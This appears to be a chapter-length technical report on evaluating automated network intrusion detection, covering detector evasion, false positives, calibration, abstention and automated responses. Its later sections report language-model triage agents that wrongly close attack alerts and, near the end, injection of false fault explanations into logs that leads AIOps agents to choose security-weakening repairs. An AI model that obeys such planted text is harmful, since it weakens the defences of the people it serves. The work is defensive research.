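A detector that flagged everything would pass any evasion test, so an evasion result means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The numbers in this example are illustrative:

| Threshold | Variants missed | Benign flows flagged | Wrong blocks per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1 of 300 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.95 | 60 of 300 | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

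A vendor could truthfully say that its detector missed only one of 300 variants and that it makes only ten wrong blocks a day, but no single threshold gives a company both results. At a threshold of 0.95, which keeps wrong blocks to ten a day, the detector misses 60 of the variants.

The test also needs benign traffic. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) points out that if a test set contains only attacks, precision is automatically 100% and false positives can't be measured. Its experiment mixed 15,000 altered attack flows with 15,000 unaltered benign ones. That is enough to reveal a large rise in false positives. But by the rule of three, even no false positives in 15,000 benign flows would only show that the rate is below 1 in 5,000, which could still mean about 2,000 wrong blocks a day on the company's network.

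Some detectors adjust their own settings while they run. One that tightens them during an attack may catch more variants but also block more legitimate users, so testers should measure false positives before, during and after the evasion test.

### What independent product tests measure

A company that lacks the resources for a long evasion test may want to rely on published results. Three well-known approaches handle evasion and false alarms very differently.

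CyberRatings.org, a non-profit, commissioned the testing company NSS Labs to test seven business firewalls. NSS Labs (2025) ran 5,752 evasion variants from 53 categories and states that no vendor paid to be included or to influence the result. Its report also advertises its managed testing service, so the company has a commercial interest in testing.

NSS Labs starts each product at 100% evasion resistance and deducts points for each kind of evasion it misses, with larger deductions for techniques that work with many attacks. A product that fails to handle TCP segmentation, which splits a message across several packets, loses 40 points. The published results match a calculation in which NSS Labs multiplies the share of exploits (attacks that take advantage of a software flaw) blocked by the resistance to exploit evasion, does the same for malware, and averages the two results.

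| Firewall | Exploits blocked | Exploit evasion resistance | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palo Alto Networks PA-1410 | 99.37% | 0% | 46.37% |
| Cisco Firepower 2130 | 92.99% | 40% | 57.34% |
| Fortinet FortiGate-200G | 100% | 60% | 79.24% |

The other four products passed every evasion test and scored between 99.16% and 99.59% overall. Judging only by exploits blocked, a buyer would have had little reason to prefer them to the Palo Alto product.

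Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks submitted new versions of their firewalls. Twenty days after the original results, *CyberRatings.org and NSS Labs Announce Follow-On Enterprise Firewall Results* (2025) reported that both had moved from the lowest rating, "Caution", to the highest, "Recommended". SDxCentral's *Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet Given All Clear After Firewall Hiccups* reported that the status of Cisco's firewall was still unresolved.

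NSS Labs also ran 6,481 legitimate samples, mainly business files and applications, through each firewall. It counted a sample as a false positive if the firewall blocked it at any point before, during or after the attacks. False-positive accuracy scores ranged from 79.94% to 99.66%. Even if a firewall blocked none of the 6,481 samples, the test could only show that its false-positive rate was below about 1 in 2,160, which is far looser than the strictest limit in the running example. The test doesn't isolate the machine-learning part of each product, and it uses a fixed set of variants instead of an adaptive search.

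Balarajah, Rossenhoevel and Monkman (2023) describe a test method in *Benchmarking Methodology for Network Security Device Performance* (RFC 9411). Testers send attacks on at least 500 known vulnerabilities while ordinary web traffic passes through the device, and they count how many attacks it blocks. The method allows no false positives in the web traffic, but test equipment generates that traffic, so it won't include unusual events such as a server migration.

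RFC 9411 is poorly suited to testing a machine-learning detector because its performance tests are not intended for devices that rely on machine learning, and it tells testers to switch such features off. It requires the same configuration for the security test, so a tester who followed it closely would measure the device without its detector. It also recommends turning on a device's protection against evasion but doesn't measure how well that protection works. NetSecOPEN, a non-profit group whose members worked on RFC 9411, has since added evasion techniques to its own tests, according to VIAVI's *Benchmarking Network Security Device Performance with Open Standards*.

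MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, acts out the known methods of real attackers and records how security products respond. These tests are called the ATT&CK Evaluations, after its catalogue of attack techniques. The latest results, published in December (MITRE, 2025), covered 11 vendors, down from 19 the year before. MITRE's announcement doesn't include who funds the evaluations, so a buyer should ask whether vendors pay to take part.

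Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes seven tests of whether products could stop an attack, one of which consisted entirely of legitimate activity. Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked something in that test. Cybereason still advertises zero false positives in the same round, possibly because its claim refers to the separate detection tests. MITRE dropped another test, in which the attacker manipulated a login management system, because malicious changes were too hard to distinguish from ordinary administration. Dropping it was understandable in a product comparison, but these are the cases where automatic responses carry the most risk.

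IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* calls MITRE's evaluations an open-book test. MITRE names the attackers months in advance, and vendors may change their settings during the test as long as the results note the change. Trend Micro, for example, advertises 100% coverage after a configuration change. Such a result shows that the vendor can make its product detect a known attack, but not that a customer's copy would have detected it. MITRE also uses fixed tools in a fixed order, so the results don't show how a product performs when the attacker changes tools. MITRE sets no pass mark and publishes no ranking.

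| Test | Who pays | Evasion | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSS Labs | Commissioned by CyberRatings.org, with no payment from vendors | 5,752 fixed variants | 6,481 legitimate samples |
| RFC 9411 | Whoever runs it | Not measured | None allowed in generated traffic |
| MITRE | Not stated in its announcement | Known attacks, without variants | One test of legitimate activity in 2025 |

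Comparing products from year to year may become harder. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined a programme run by the British company SE Labs while MITRE's evaluations are changing. Some newer tests also provide little information about failures. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) announced that 11 of 14 products for protecting computers had reached a combined score of 92% across 50 attack scenarios. It did not name the other three, and a combined score does not show which attacks got through.

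Published tests are most useful for ruling products out. If a firewall misses common evasions in a public test, the company can ask for a corrected version before spending money on its own test. The company still needs its own test if the firewall scores well, because none of these programmes uses the company's traffic, threshold or response rule.

### Hardening a detector that fails

If attackers can evade a detector too easily, its developers can try adversarial training, which adds altered attacks to the training data. The full version searches for new alterations throughout training. Instead of minimising the ordinary loss, it looks for parameters θ that minimise:

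Σ max ℓ(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all allowed changes δ

For each example, adversarial training finds the allowed change that most increases the current model's error, then adjusts the model to reduce that error. A version that needs less computation calculates the altered examples once and reuses them. Nasr and colleagues report that this version quickly fails against adaptive attacks. The full version has given meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of change the search allowed.

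Adversarial training on small changes to the features doesn't prepare a detector for an attacker who changes a tool's settings, which is a serious limit for traffic. To prepare for that, developers have to run the tools with many settings and record the results, which is slower than calculating changes to the features. Alatawi notes that several earlier studies of traffic detectors found adversarial training helpful, while one found it did little for some types of model.

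Adversarial training can also increase false positives. In the language-model experiments, many successful attacks looked so harmless that the filters could not have flagged them without flagging a lot more benign text. Teaching a traffic detector to catch data theft that imitates a backup could cause it to block real backups.

Common summary scores can obscure a large increase in wrong blocks. Alatawi's Robustness Index combines the attack success rate with balanced accuracy and other measures. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: malicious items classified correctly and benign items classified correctly. If the false-positive rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, balanced accuracy falls by less than 0.05 percentage points, but wrong blocks on the company's network rise from about 1,000 a day to 10,000.

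Another approach is to use only features that attackers can't easily change. The size of a server's replies, for example, helps detect break-ins but not stolen data being sent to a server the attacker runs, so developers have to choose features for each kind of attack. This approach discards useful information, because packet sizes and timing may be easy to alter but still reveal many attackers who make no effort to hide.

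Suppose the full detector catches 95% of ordinary attacks and 40% of evasive ones. A restricted version, set to the same false-positive rate, catches 85% and 70%. If q is the share of attacks that are evasive, the restricted version catches more overall when:

0.85(1 − q) + 0.70q > 0.95(1 − q) + 0.40q

This simplifies to q > 0.25, so the restricted version is better only if more than a quarter of attacks are evasive. The company probably won't know that share in advance, and it may rise once blocking gives attackers a reason to adapt. Evasive attacks may also do more damage on average, which would make the restricted version better at a lower share.

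Whichever method the developers choose, they produce a new detector that hasn't passed any of the earlier tests. If they train it on the variant that succeeded and the testers rerun the same 300 variants, a perfect score may only show that the detector has learned those variants. The testers should keep some families of evasion out of the training data and run a new adaptive search with the same budget.

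They also need to repeat the false-positive test on fresh traffic. A fix for TCP segmentation, for example, could affect ordinary connections, because legitimate traffic uses segmentation too. NSS Labs recommends regular testing because rapid product updates can introduce new faults. If hardening raises the false-positive rate from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million, it adds nine wrong blocks a day at the company's scale, enough to fail a gate that allows only one.

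## What a confidence score can justify

The thresholds in the evasion test are cut-offs on the detector's score. On the company's network, 999 out of 1,000 flows that score 0.99 may be benign, so blocking at that score could be wrong far more often than once in 100 times. The score therefore can't be read as the chance that an action is correct, and attackers can often influence it.

### Four numbers called confidence

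People use the word "confidence" for at least four different numbers:

| Number | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | The model's own output | How often flows with that score are malicious |
| Calibrated probability | A raw score adjusted to match outcomes in labelled data | Whether live traffic resembles those data |
| Unfamiliarity | A comparison between the flow and past examples | Whether the unusual flow is malicious |
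| Stated certainty | Text that a language model writes | How often the model is right when it writes that figure |

These numbers can conflict for the same event. Traffic from a newly installed backup program might have a raw score of 0.99, a calibrated probability of 0.1% and a high unfamiliarity score, while a triage agent writes that it is 80% certain the alert is harmless.

*Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) distinguishes between uncertainty measures calculated from a model's own output and those that use a second model to predict whether the first is right. If a detector is confidently wrong, a measure based only on its output will usually miss the error.

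### Calibration

A detector is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten of the flows it scores 0.9 are malicious. The usual summary of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort N flows into bins by score and calculate:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |m_b − s_b|

Here n_b is the number of flows in bin b, m_b is the share of them that are malicious and s_b is their average score. Suppose one bin has 800 flows with an average score of 0.1, and 10% of them are malicious. The only other bin has 200 flows with an average score of 0.9, and 60% of them are malicious. The ECE is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

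*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that neural networks had become worse calibrated even as their error rates fell. It recommended temperature scaling, which divides the model's outputs by a constant T before the softmax step. Developers choose T using labelled examples held out from training. With T = 2, a score of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1) becomes about 0.91 (odds of about 10 to 1). *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling doesn't change the model's accuracy.

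Temperature scaling still helps on recent detectors. In *VX-One*, Santillana (2026) tested a small neural network that scores network flows and names the type of attack. On UNSW-NB15, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the attack-type output from 0.098 to 0.050.

A detector can have a low ECE even when the scores that matter most for blocking are badly wrong. Suppose the original detector in the running example gives a score of 0.99 to every flow it flags and a score near zero to the rest. Fewer than 1% of the flagged flows are malicious, so their scores are too high by about 0.98. But the flagged flows make up only 0.1% of the traffic, so they add only 0.001 to the ECE. The detector would look almost perfectly calibrated even though nearly every block would be wrong. A company should therefore ask for the calibration of the flagged flows alone.

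Good calibration also doesn't show that a detector can find attacks. On the company's network, a detector that gave every flow a score of 0.00001 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish attacks from other traffic. Santillana found a milder case in Kitsune, which had an ECE of 0.037 after calibration but an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

Santillana also tested two commercial models, TypeSafe's Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1, without extra training on network traffic. Vendors sell this class of product as returning calibrated probabilities. On 2,021 flows, Microsoft's model had the lower ECE, at 0.118 against 0.265, but both models did little better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57.

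### Correcting a score for the base rate

Elkan's base-rate correction, which earlier reduced a score of 0.97 to 0.03%, also applies to higher scores. If a detector trained on equal numbers of malicious and benign flows and is well calibrated on similar data, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. This means that flows with this score are 99 times as common among malicious traffic as among benign traffic. Multiplying the ratio by the live base-rate odds gives:

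live odds = 99 × (1 / 99,999) ≈ 0.00099

That is a probability of about 0.1%. If the system blocked 1,000 flows with this score, about 999 would be legitimate. The table applies the same correction to other scores.

| Score from balanced training data | Likelihood ratio | Probability at a base rate of 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 999 | 1% |
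| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 0.99999 | 99,999 | 50% |
| 0.9999999 | 9,999,999 | 99% |

To be 99% likely to be correct, a block therefore needs a score of 0.9999999, or a detector whose scores already reflect the live base rate. If half of all attacks scored that high, the score would be accurate only if no more than one benign flow in 20 million did too. By the rule of three, the company would need about 60 million independent benign flows to support that rate.

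Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 for every value of T, while the corrected probability is 0.001%. Santillana proves more generally that a change in the base rate requires a separate multiplier for each class.

Santillana's results also show how much precision can vary on one network. He combined a conventional signature engine with VX-One and estimated their joint precision on each day of CICIDS2017. Precision was 99.8% on Friday, when attacks made up 41% of flows, but only 55% on Thursday, when they made up 0.5%. A higher false-positive rate on Thursday explains part of the difference, and the scarcity of attacks explains much of the rest. Santillana concluded that on days like Thursday the detector should advise rather than drop traffic automatically.

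A company can avoid relying on the training proportions by counting its own flows. For example, its recorded traffic might contain an average of 50 benign flows a day that score between 0.99 and 0.999, and 20% of its staged attack flows might score in the same range. If it receives 100 malicious flows a day, it can expect 20 of them in that range, so the probability that a flow in the range is malicious is 20 / 70, or 29%.

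Both methods assume that the proportions of attacks and benign traffic have changed but their characteristics have not. Santillana trained detectors on the earlier days of CICIDS2017 and tested them on the last day, which included port scans missing from the training data. The supervised models had an ECE of 0.39 to 0.45, compared with 0.001 or less on a random split of the same dataset. Methods that estimate the base rate from unlabelled traffic gave 4% or lower when the true rate was 55.5%.

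Updating the calibration with labels that arrived a day late helped only a little. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, fell from 0.539 to 0.504, still worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. One flawed dataset can't show how quickly calibration decays elsewhere, but it does show that a detector with a low expected calibration error (ECE) on a random split may be poorly calibrated on next week's traffic.

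### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one answer, with a guarantee of how often the set includes the correct label. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, describes the standard version:

1. Set aside n labelled flows that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a nonconformity score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its correct label.
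3. Choose an acceptable error rate α, sort the nonconformity scores, and use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off.
4. For each new flow, include every label whose nonconformity score is no higher than the cut-off.

With 999 calibration flows and α = 5%, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.4, the set includes any label the model gives a probability of at least 0.6. A flow with probabilities of 0.97 malicious and 0.03 benign gets the set {malicious}, while one with 0.55 and 0.45 gets an empty set. Li sends a flow to an analyst unless its set contains exactly one label.

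If y is the correct label for a new flow x and C(x) is its set, then:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any model, even a poor one, as long as the new flow and the calibration flows are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. This roughly assumes that new traffic resembles the calibration data.

It is also an average over all flows. On the company's network, a method that always returned {benign} would be right 99.999% of the time and miss every attack. Li found that the sets for some rare attack types contained the correct label only 48% to 60% of the time, although the overall rate was close to 95%. Using a separate cut-off for each label raised the worst of these rates to at least 94%.

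Even separate cut-offs don't make a block safe. With a 99.9% guarantee for benign flows, the sets for 10,000 benign flows a day can still leave out "benign". Reducing that to one a day requires α of about 1 in 10 million, so step 3 needs about 10 million benign calibration flows to produce a usable cut-off.

The larger problem is that attackers can make new traffic differ from the calibration data. To test this with language models fine-tuned to classify flows, Li altered features an attacker might control, such as packet counts and durations, by random amounts. On the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017, prediction sets designed to include the correct label 95% of the time did so only 36% to 39% of the time.

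Recalibrating on similarly altered flows restored the guarantee, but the sets then contained an average of 4.2 to 4.5 of the five possible labels. A set that large is almost certain to include the right label, but it doesn't help the system decide whether to block. The results were better on HIKARI-2021, where the rate fell only to about 84% and recalibration restored it with sets close to a single label. XGBoost, an unrelated type of model, showed the same pattern on all three datasets that Li tested, so switching models may not help.

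A stronger attack, which repeatedly queried the model's score, lowered coverage by up to 19 percentage points even after this recalibration. Li responded by using only features that the attacker could not change, directly or indirectly. None of 180 attack attempts then altered the model's input, but accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points. These were feature-space tests, so they don't establish which changes an attacker could make in real traffic.

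### Abstention

Instead of guaranteeing a set of labels, a system can use the same statistics to decide when to ignore the detector's answer. This is the idea behind Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues introduced in 2017, and its successor Transcendent, from Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*. Both compare a new item with earlier examples of the class that the model has predicted. The result is the item's credibility:

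credibility = (earlier examples at least as unusual as the new item) / (all earlier examples in that class)

Suppose a detector calls a flow malicious, but only four of 1,000 known malicious flows were at least as unusual for that class. The prediction's credibility is that fraction, 0.004. If the threshold for malicious predictions is 0.05, the system abstains, even if the raw score is 0.99. Developers choose a threshold for each class by checking how well it separates correct from incorrect predictions.

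Jordaney and colleagues tested Transcend on Android malware and on families of Windows malware, and found that it identified unreliable predictions better than a threshold on the model's probabilities. Barbero and colleagues later pointed out that the Android test had joined two separate datasets, which made the new apps unusually easy to recognise as different. The original method also retrained the classifier once for every training example, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years of processor time on Barbero and colleagues' larger dataset.

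Transcendent reduces the work by comparing new items with one or more held-out groups. Using a collection of 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps, Barbero and colleagues trained a classifier on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. The version with several groups and a majority vote raised the AUT for F1 from 0.48 to 0.95 on the predictions it kept, while a threshold on raw probabilities reached only 0.53. Two other versions kept F1 above 0.8 for two years, and the classifier would have missed all the malware they rejected.

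These results are strong, but they depend on someone dealing with the rejected items. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day, well below the 80 a day that an earlier study estimated a company could label. But the dataset contained only about 142 apps a day, so Transcendent rejected nearly a fifth of them. The same share of the company's traffic would be almost 2 million flows a day. Even if the system could abstain only on the 10,095 flows that the original detector flags, analysts would get about 1,900 cases.

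The study is also old and covers apps rather than flows. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted Transcendent to network traffic and used low credibility as a signal to retrain. Their own recordings came from ten household devices, and the attacks were all floods of traffic, which are easier to notice than stealthy data theft. Their nonconformity score is 1 minus the model's probability for its own prediction, so a new attack that the model calls benign with a probability of 0.999 will look like typical benign traffic, and the system won't abstain.

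Santillana found many errors of this kind by removing one family of attacks at a time from the training data and then testing the model on that family. On UNSW-NB15, abstaining whenever the model's highest probability was below 0.99 caught an average of 97% of the unfamiliar attacks across families. On CICIDS2017, the same rule caught only 18%. The model's median confidence was at least 0.999 for five of the seven families, and it labelled most of the unfamiliar flows as normal. A separate malicious-or-benign output did well on some families but ranked port scans below benign traffic more often than above it.

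Unfamiliar legitimate activity can also get a very high score. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested a neural network that reads the raw bytes of Windows files. When he left benign files built with one common set of programming tools out of the training data, the network gave 18% of them a malware score above 0.999. Another model that used the files' structure still separated them from malware almost perfectly. Abstention can catch some unreliable answers, but a company has to test it on attacks and legitimate software that were not used to train or calibrate the model.

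### A language model's stated certainty

The problem is harder to see in a triage agent, because it can give a plausible explanation along with its confidence. Tsegai and colleagues instructed their agent to reserve a confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. That may make the agent more careful, but it doesn't show that those verdicts are right 80% of the time.

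Developers can get a confidence figure by asking the model for one, reading the probability it assigned to the words of its answer, or generating several answers and checking whether they agree. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) compared such methods and found that models were systematically overconfident about whether code was secure. A study from the security company CrowdStrike found a similar problem in a different task, triaging alerts.

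Khanna, Nandan and colleagues trained a model on human-labelled alerts from Windows computers (*Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, 2026). The model wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The reasoning had already determined the verdict, so the model gave the final word a probability close to 1 whether the verdict was right or wrong.

The team therefore trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and estimate whether the verdict was correct. Without this training, the second model gave nearly every verdict a confidence of about 0.73, so no threshold could separate the reliable verdicts from the rest.

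CrowdStrike's analysts were comfortable closing alerts automatically if 98% of those closed were benign. The team set a threshold that achieved this on two weeks of data, but the following week only 90.8% of the closed alerts were benign. The number of malicious alerts per 1,000 closed had risen from 20 to 92. Precision at the threshold for prioritising malicious alerts barely changed over the same period, from 99.0% to 98.9%. A single overall accuracy figure would not have shown this difference.

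The paper estimates that an analyst spends about an hour on each alert. At the intended precision, closing alerts automatically saves 50 hours of work for each malicious alert closed by mistake, but at the precision measured a week later, it saves about 11. The cost rule determines whether either trade is worthwhile, but a company that approved the first might well refuse the second.

Canale's simulation suggests that limits set outside the model can reduce the number of attacks it wrongly dismisses. He simulated a company network with 26 types of attack and let a language model close any alert it labelled benign with a stated confidence of 0.7 or more. The model removed 90% of the false positives it received, but it also removed 31% to 44% of the attacks from the analysts' queue. Requiring a confidence of 0.9 and barring the model from closing the riskiest alerts recovered about a third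 of those attacks.

The best design used fixed rules to send high-risk alerts to analysts, so 80% of the detected attacks reached a person regardless of the model's output. The model wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it, but zero errors in 25 independent cases can't rule out an error rate of 11%. On three new simulated networks, it closed four attacks. Overall, the system kept 61% of attacks in the first test, 57% in the second and 17% for types of attack it had not been tuned on. These figures come from one researcher's simulation, which assumes unusually complete logs.

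### Does high confidence make an action safe?

People who favor acting on high scores usually argue that a score of 0.99 means the activity is almost certainly malicious, and that a second detector can confirm it. They add that the system can leave a case to a person when it is less confident, and conclude that the rest should be safe to handle automatically.

A raw score of 0.99 doesn't justify claiming that a flow is almost certainly malicious, because malicious flows are rare in network traffic. The company can correct for this by measuring how often flows with that score are malicious on its own network. But the corrected figure applies only to attackers who behave like those in the test.

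An attacker who can evade the detector will aim for a confidently benign score. In the password-guessing experiment by Verkerken and colleagues, changing one setting got every flow past the detector. If altered attacks get a particular score as often as benign traffic does, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the score doesn't indicate whether the flow is malicious. A confidently benign score is therefore weaker grounds for closing an alert than its stated probability suggests. Evasion is less of a problem for confidently malicious scores, since attackers don't want their own traffic blocked, though they may try to get someone else's blocked.

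Attackers can also try to fool a language model by writing a cover story into a field it reads, such as a job description. In Canale's simulation, these stories made the model close more attack alerts, and attackers who adapted them could still get past the 0.9 confidence limit. His best design lost none of the seven attacks that an adaptive attacker targeted, but seven is too few to rule out luck.

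As with the earlier pair of detectors that had to agree, a second detector helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. If each has a likelihood ratio of 99, the first alert on the company's network brings the probability to 0.1%, and an independent second alert would raise it to about 9%. If both detectors rely on the same clue, the probability stays at 0.1%.

Santillana gives a simple proof that good calibration doesn't solve this. Suppose two perfectly calibrated detectors each assign a 50% probability to an event. Multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both events occur, but the true chance is 50% if they are the same event and zero if they can't happen together. He therefore advises against multiplying scores. The company can instead run both detectors on the same recorded traffic, count how often they make the same mistake, and then repeat the evasion test against the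 pair.

Leaving uncertain cases to a person also works only while the person can keep up. An attacker could fill the abstention queue with strange but harmless traffic, which is easy to produce, and then start the real attack. This is an inference, since none of these studies tested flooding the queue.

When the queue is full, the system needs a default for uncertain traffic. If it lets that traffic through, an attacker can slip past, but if it blocks it, an attacker can cut off legitimate users by filling the queue. Grouping cases by source would turn a flood from one laptop into a single case, though an attacker with many addresses could get around this. A less disruptive check can also reduce the load. For suspected fake accounts, Barbero and colleagues suggest a CAPTCHA when the prediction is unreliable and proof of identity when it is reliable. The evasion test should include a flooded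 queue that contains a staged attack.

The action may be a mistake even if the activity is certainly malicious. In the hospital example, isolating the records server can do more harm than it prevents.

### Matching scores to actions

A score is still useful for ranking cases and for choosing among actions the system already has authority to take, but that authority has to come from passing a gate. If the system has passed the gate for blocking outside addresses but not the one for isolating servers, a score of 0.9999 should let it block an address, but it should still have to ask an analyst before isolating a server.

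A company can set a blocking threshold without calibrated probabilities. In the running example, it chooses the threshold using a month of recorded traffic. If it allows one wrong block a day, it can sort that month's benign flows by score and set the threshold at the 31st highest, so that only 30 benign flows score above it. The later test checks whether the limit holds on new traffic. Setting the threshold this way requires only a reliable ranking, so a detector with a poor ECE may still be suitable for blocking. Calibration matters more when the company wants to compare the expected costs of several actions.

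The table gives illustrative thresholds for the running example.

| Action | Basis for the threshold | If the score doesn't qualify | What the evasion test should check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Escalate | No fixed threshold, because analysts work down a ranked list | The case waits lower in the list | Whether an altered attack drops below the point analysts reach |
| Hold a connection for 15 minutes | About 100 benign flows a day score above it | Escalate | Whether a flood of holds hides a real attack |
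| Block an outside address for an hour | About one benign flow a day scores above it | Hold | Whether a reliable variant stays below it and reaches its goal within 24 hours |
| Isolate an office laptop | At most one wrongly isolated laptop a month | Block, or ask for approval | Whether the attack moves to another machine before the score is high enough |
| Close an alert | At most 2% of closed alerts are malicious, measured on the most recent data | Leave it open | Whether any reliable variant gets a serious attack closed |

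Testers need to measure evasion separately at each threshold. Suppose the system holds connections that score above 0.95 and blocks addresses that score above 0.999. A variant that lowers an attack's score from 0.9995 to 0.96 evades the block but still triggers the hold, so the attack fails if an analyst responds in time. A variant that scores 0.9 evades both. Testing only at 0.999 would count both variants as evasions without showing that the hold can stop the first, while testing only at 0.95 would miss that the first evades the block.

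Recalibration can also change which flows reach a threshold. With T = 2, a score of 0.999 becomes about 0.97, so a system that still blocks at 0.999 or above would stop blocking that flow, although its rank hasn't changed. The company should convert its thresholds whenever it changes the calibration, and check on recorded traffic that the same flows still qualify for each action.

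## Testing the automated response

A well-chosen threshold limits how often the system acts on legitimate traffic, but it doesn't show that the action will work. Suppose the detector correctly flags an office laptop that is sending stolen files to an outside server. The network may reassign the laptop's address before the system acts, so that the system isolates a colleague's laptop instead. The response rule might cut off the whole floor, or act an hour after the last file was sent. Isolating the right laptop might also stop a program that the payroll system needs. More tests of the detector would not reveal these problems, because the detector was right in every case. Testers have to trigger the response and measure its effects on the attack and on everyone else.

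### Measuring the response

| Measure | How to calculate it | What a bad result can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate users cut off | People affected × minutes without service | A wrong target, too wide a scope, or a hidden dependency |
| Time to contain | From the first malicious action until the attacker can do no more | Slow detection, approval or enforcement |
| Time to undo | From the decision to reverse the action until users can work again | An action that is harder to reverse than expected |
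| Attack progress stopped | 1 − (progress with the response on / progress with it off) | An action that works but doesn't stop the attack |

Testers should measure containment time from the first malicious action, not from the alert, because otherwise a slow detector would look as good as a fast one. If an attacker copies data from a laptop at a steady rate over 100 minutes, isolating the laptop after 10 minutes stops 90% of the theft, and isolating it after 90 minutes stops 10%. Blocking the outside server instead might stop none of it, even if the block does what the rule requires, because the malware could switch to a second server five minutes later and finish copying the data slightly late.

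*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes several unexpected problems in testing a defending agent on a cyber range, an isolated network for staging attacks. The researchers initially let the agent remove user accounts, some of which turned out to support running services. When the agent switched machines off, users switched them back on. The researchers had also assumed that every defensive action succeeded, and they concluded that querying the network for confirmation would be more robust. At one point their attack software performed badly and they credited the defender. They later began each day by running the attack with no defender, much like running attacks with the detector off in an evasion test.

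A company's testers should check each action from outside the response system, for example by trying to reach an isolated laptop from another machine. Some benchmarks don't allow such checks. *SecRespond* (2026) gives agents a read-only copy of a compromised machine's disk in each of ten scenarios. That suits a test of investigation, but it can't show whether a wrong action would interrupt anyone's work, because nobody is using the machine.

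### Provoked blocks

An attacker can also turn a working response against the company. In a provoked block, the attacker deliberately triggers the detector, rather than evading it, to cause a control action against a legitimate party.

An attacker can try to make the system block a legitimate address by forging the source of an attack. With some kinds of traffic, a sender can put somebody else's address on the packets, so a system that blocks every address that appears to attack it could block a supplier. A full TCP connection is harder to fake because both sides have to exchange packets before any data flows, so the response rule can require a completed connection before it blocks an address. Testers can check this rule by sending forged traffic in the name of a spare address that stands in for the supplier. They should also attack from an address that legitimate users share, such as the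 exit point of a mobile network. Requiring a completed connection won't protect those users, because the attacker's connection is real.

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes a related weakness in systems that wrote their own signatures, the patterns a filter uses to recognise malicious traffic. Researchers wanted these systems to stop new worms, programs that spread by themselves. In an allergy attack, the attacker feeds the system traffic that leads it to write a signature matching legitimate requests, and the filter then blocks those requests.

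In a later paper, Chung and Mok (2007) argued that checking each new signature against a recording of normal traffic fails as a remedy when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they presented two attacks that such a check can't stop. The company's recordings have a gap of this kind, since traffic recorded in March includes no visits to a web page published in April. Its false-positive test also uses traffic that nobody has manipulated, so the upper bound from the rule of three doesn't cover mistakes that an attacker is trying to cause.

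Chung and Mok studied generated signatures rather than flow scores, so their argument applies most directly to a detector that retrains on recent traffic or adds its own blocking rules. If the model and rules are fixed, the attacker has to imitate the legitimate party or share its address.

A response can also do harm when it correctly targets an attack. In 2005, *Fast and Automated Generation of Attack Signatures* pointed out that terminating a program after each attack could cause constant restarts, making the service unavailable while the attacks continued. To test for this, the company can repeat one staged attack 100 times in an hour and measure how long legitimate users go without the service.

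A broader test would give the testers one outside machine, one ordinary laptop and a list of targets, such as a supplier's address and the payroll server. They would have a fixed time to make the detector cut off each target. As in the evasion test, passing should depend on the worst result, not the average. In the earlier hospital example, isolating the records server cost $300,000. Anyone who could trigger that isolation could cause the same loss without getting into the server.

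### Misleading a language-model responder

A language model that reads logs before it acts gives attackers another way to provoke a harmful response. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that whoever contacts the system supplies the file names, the request details and the text that identifies their browser. An accurate log copies these, so the attacker writes part of what the model reads.

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested what an outsider could do to agents that diagnose faults in computer systems and propose or carry out repairs. The attacker had no inside access and knew nothing about the agent, but could put false explanations of a fault into the system's records through its public interface. The team wanted the agent to choose a repair that weakened security, such as going back to an old version of a program with known flaws.

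The experiment covered three applications, two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs, with five trials of each combination. The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. GPT-4o chose the harmful repair 96% of the time and GPT-4.1 84%. Another language model judged whether each repair matched the attacker's aim, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. Both models are old and newer ones may resist the attack better, but an attacker can usually try more than once.

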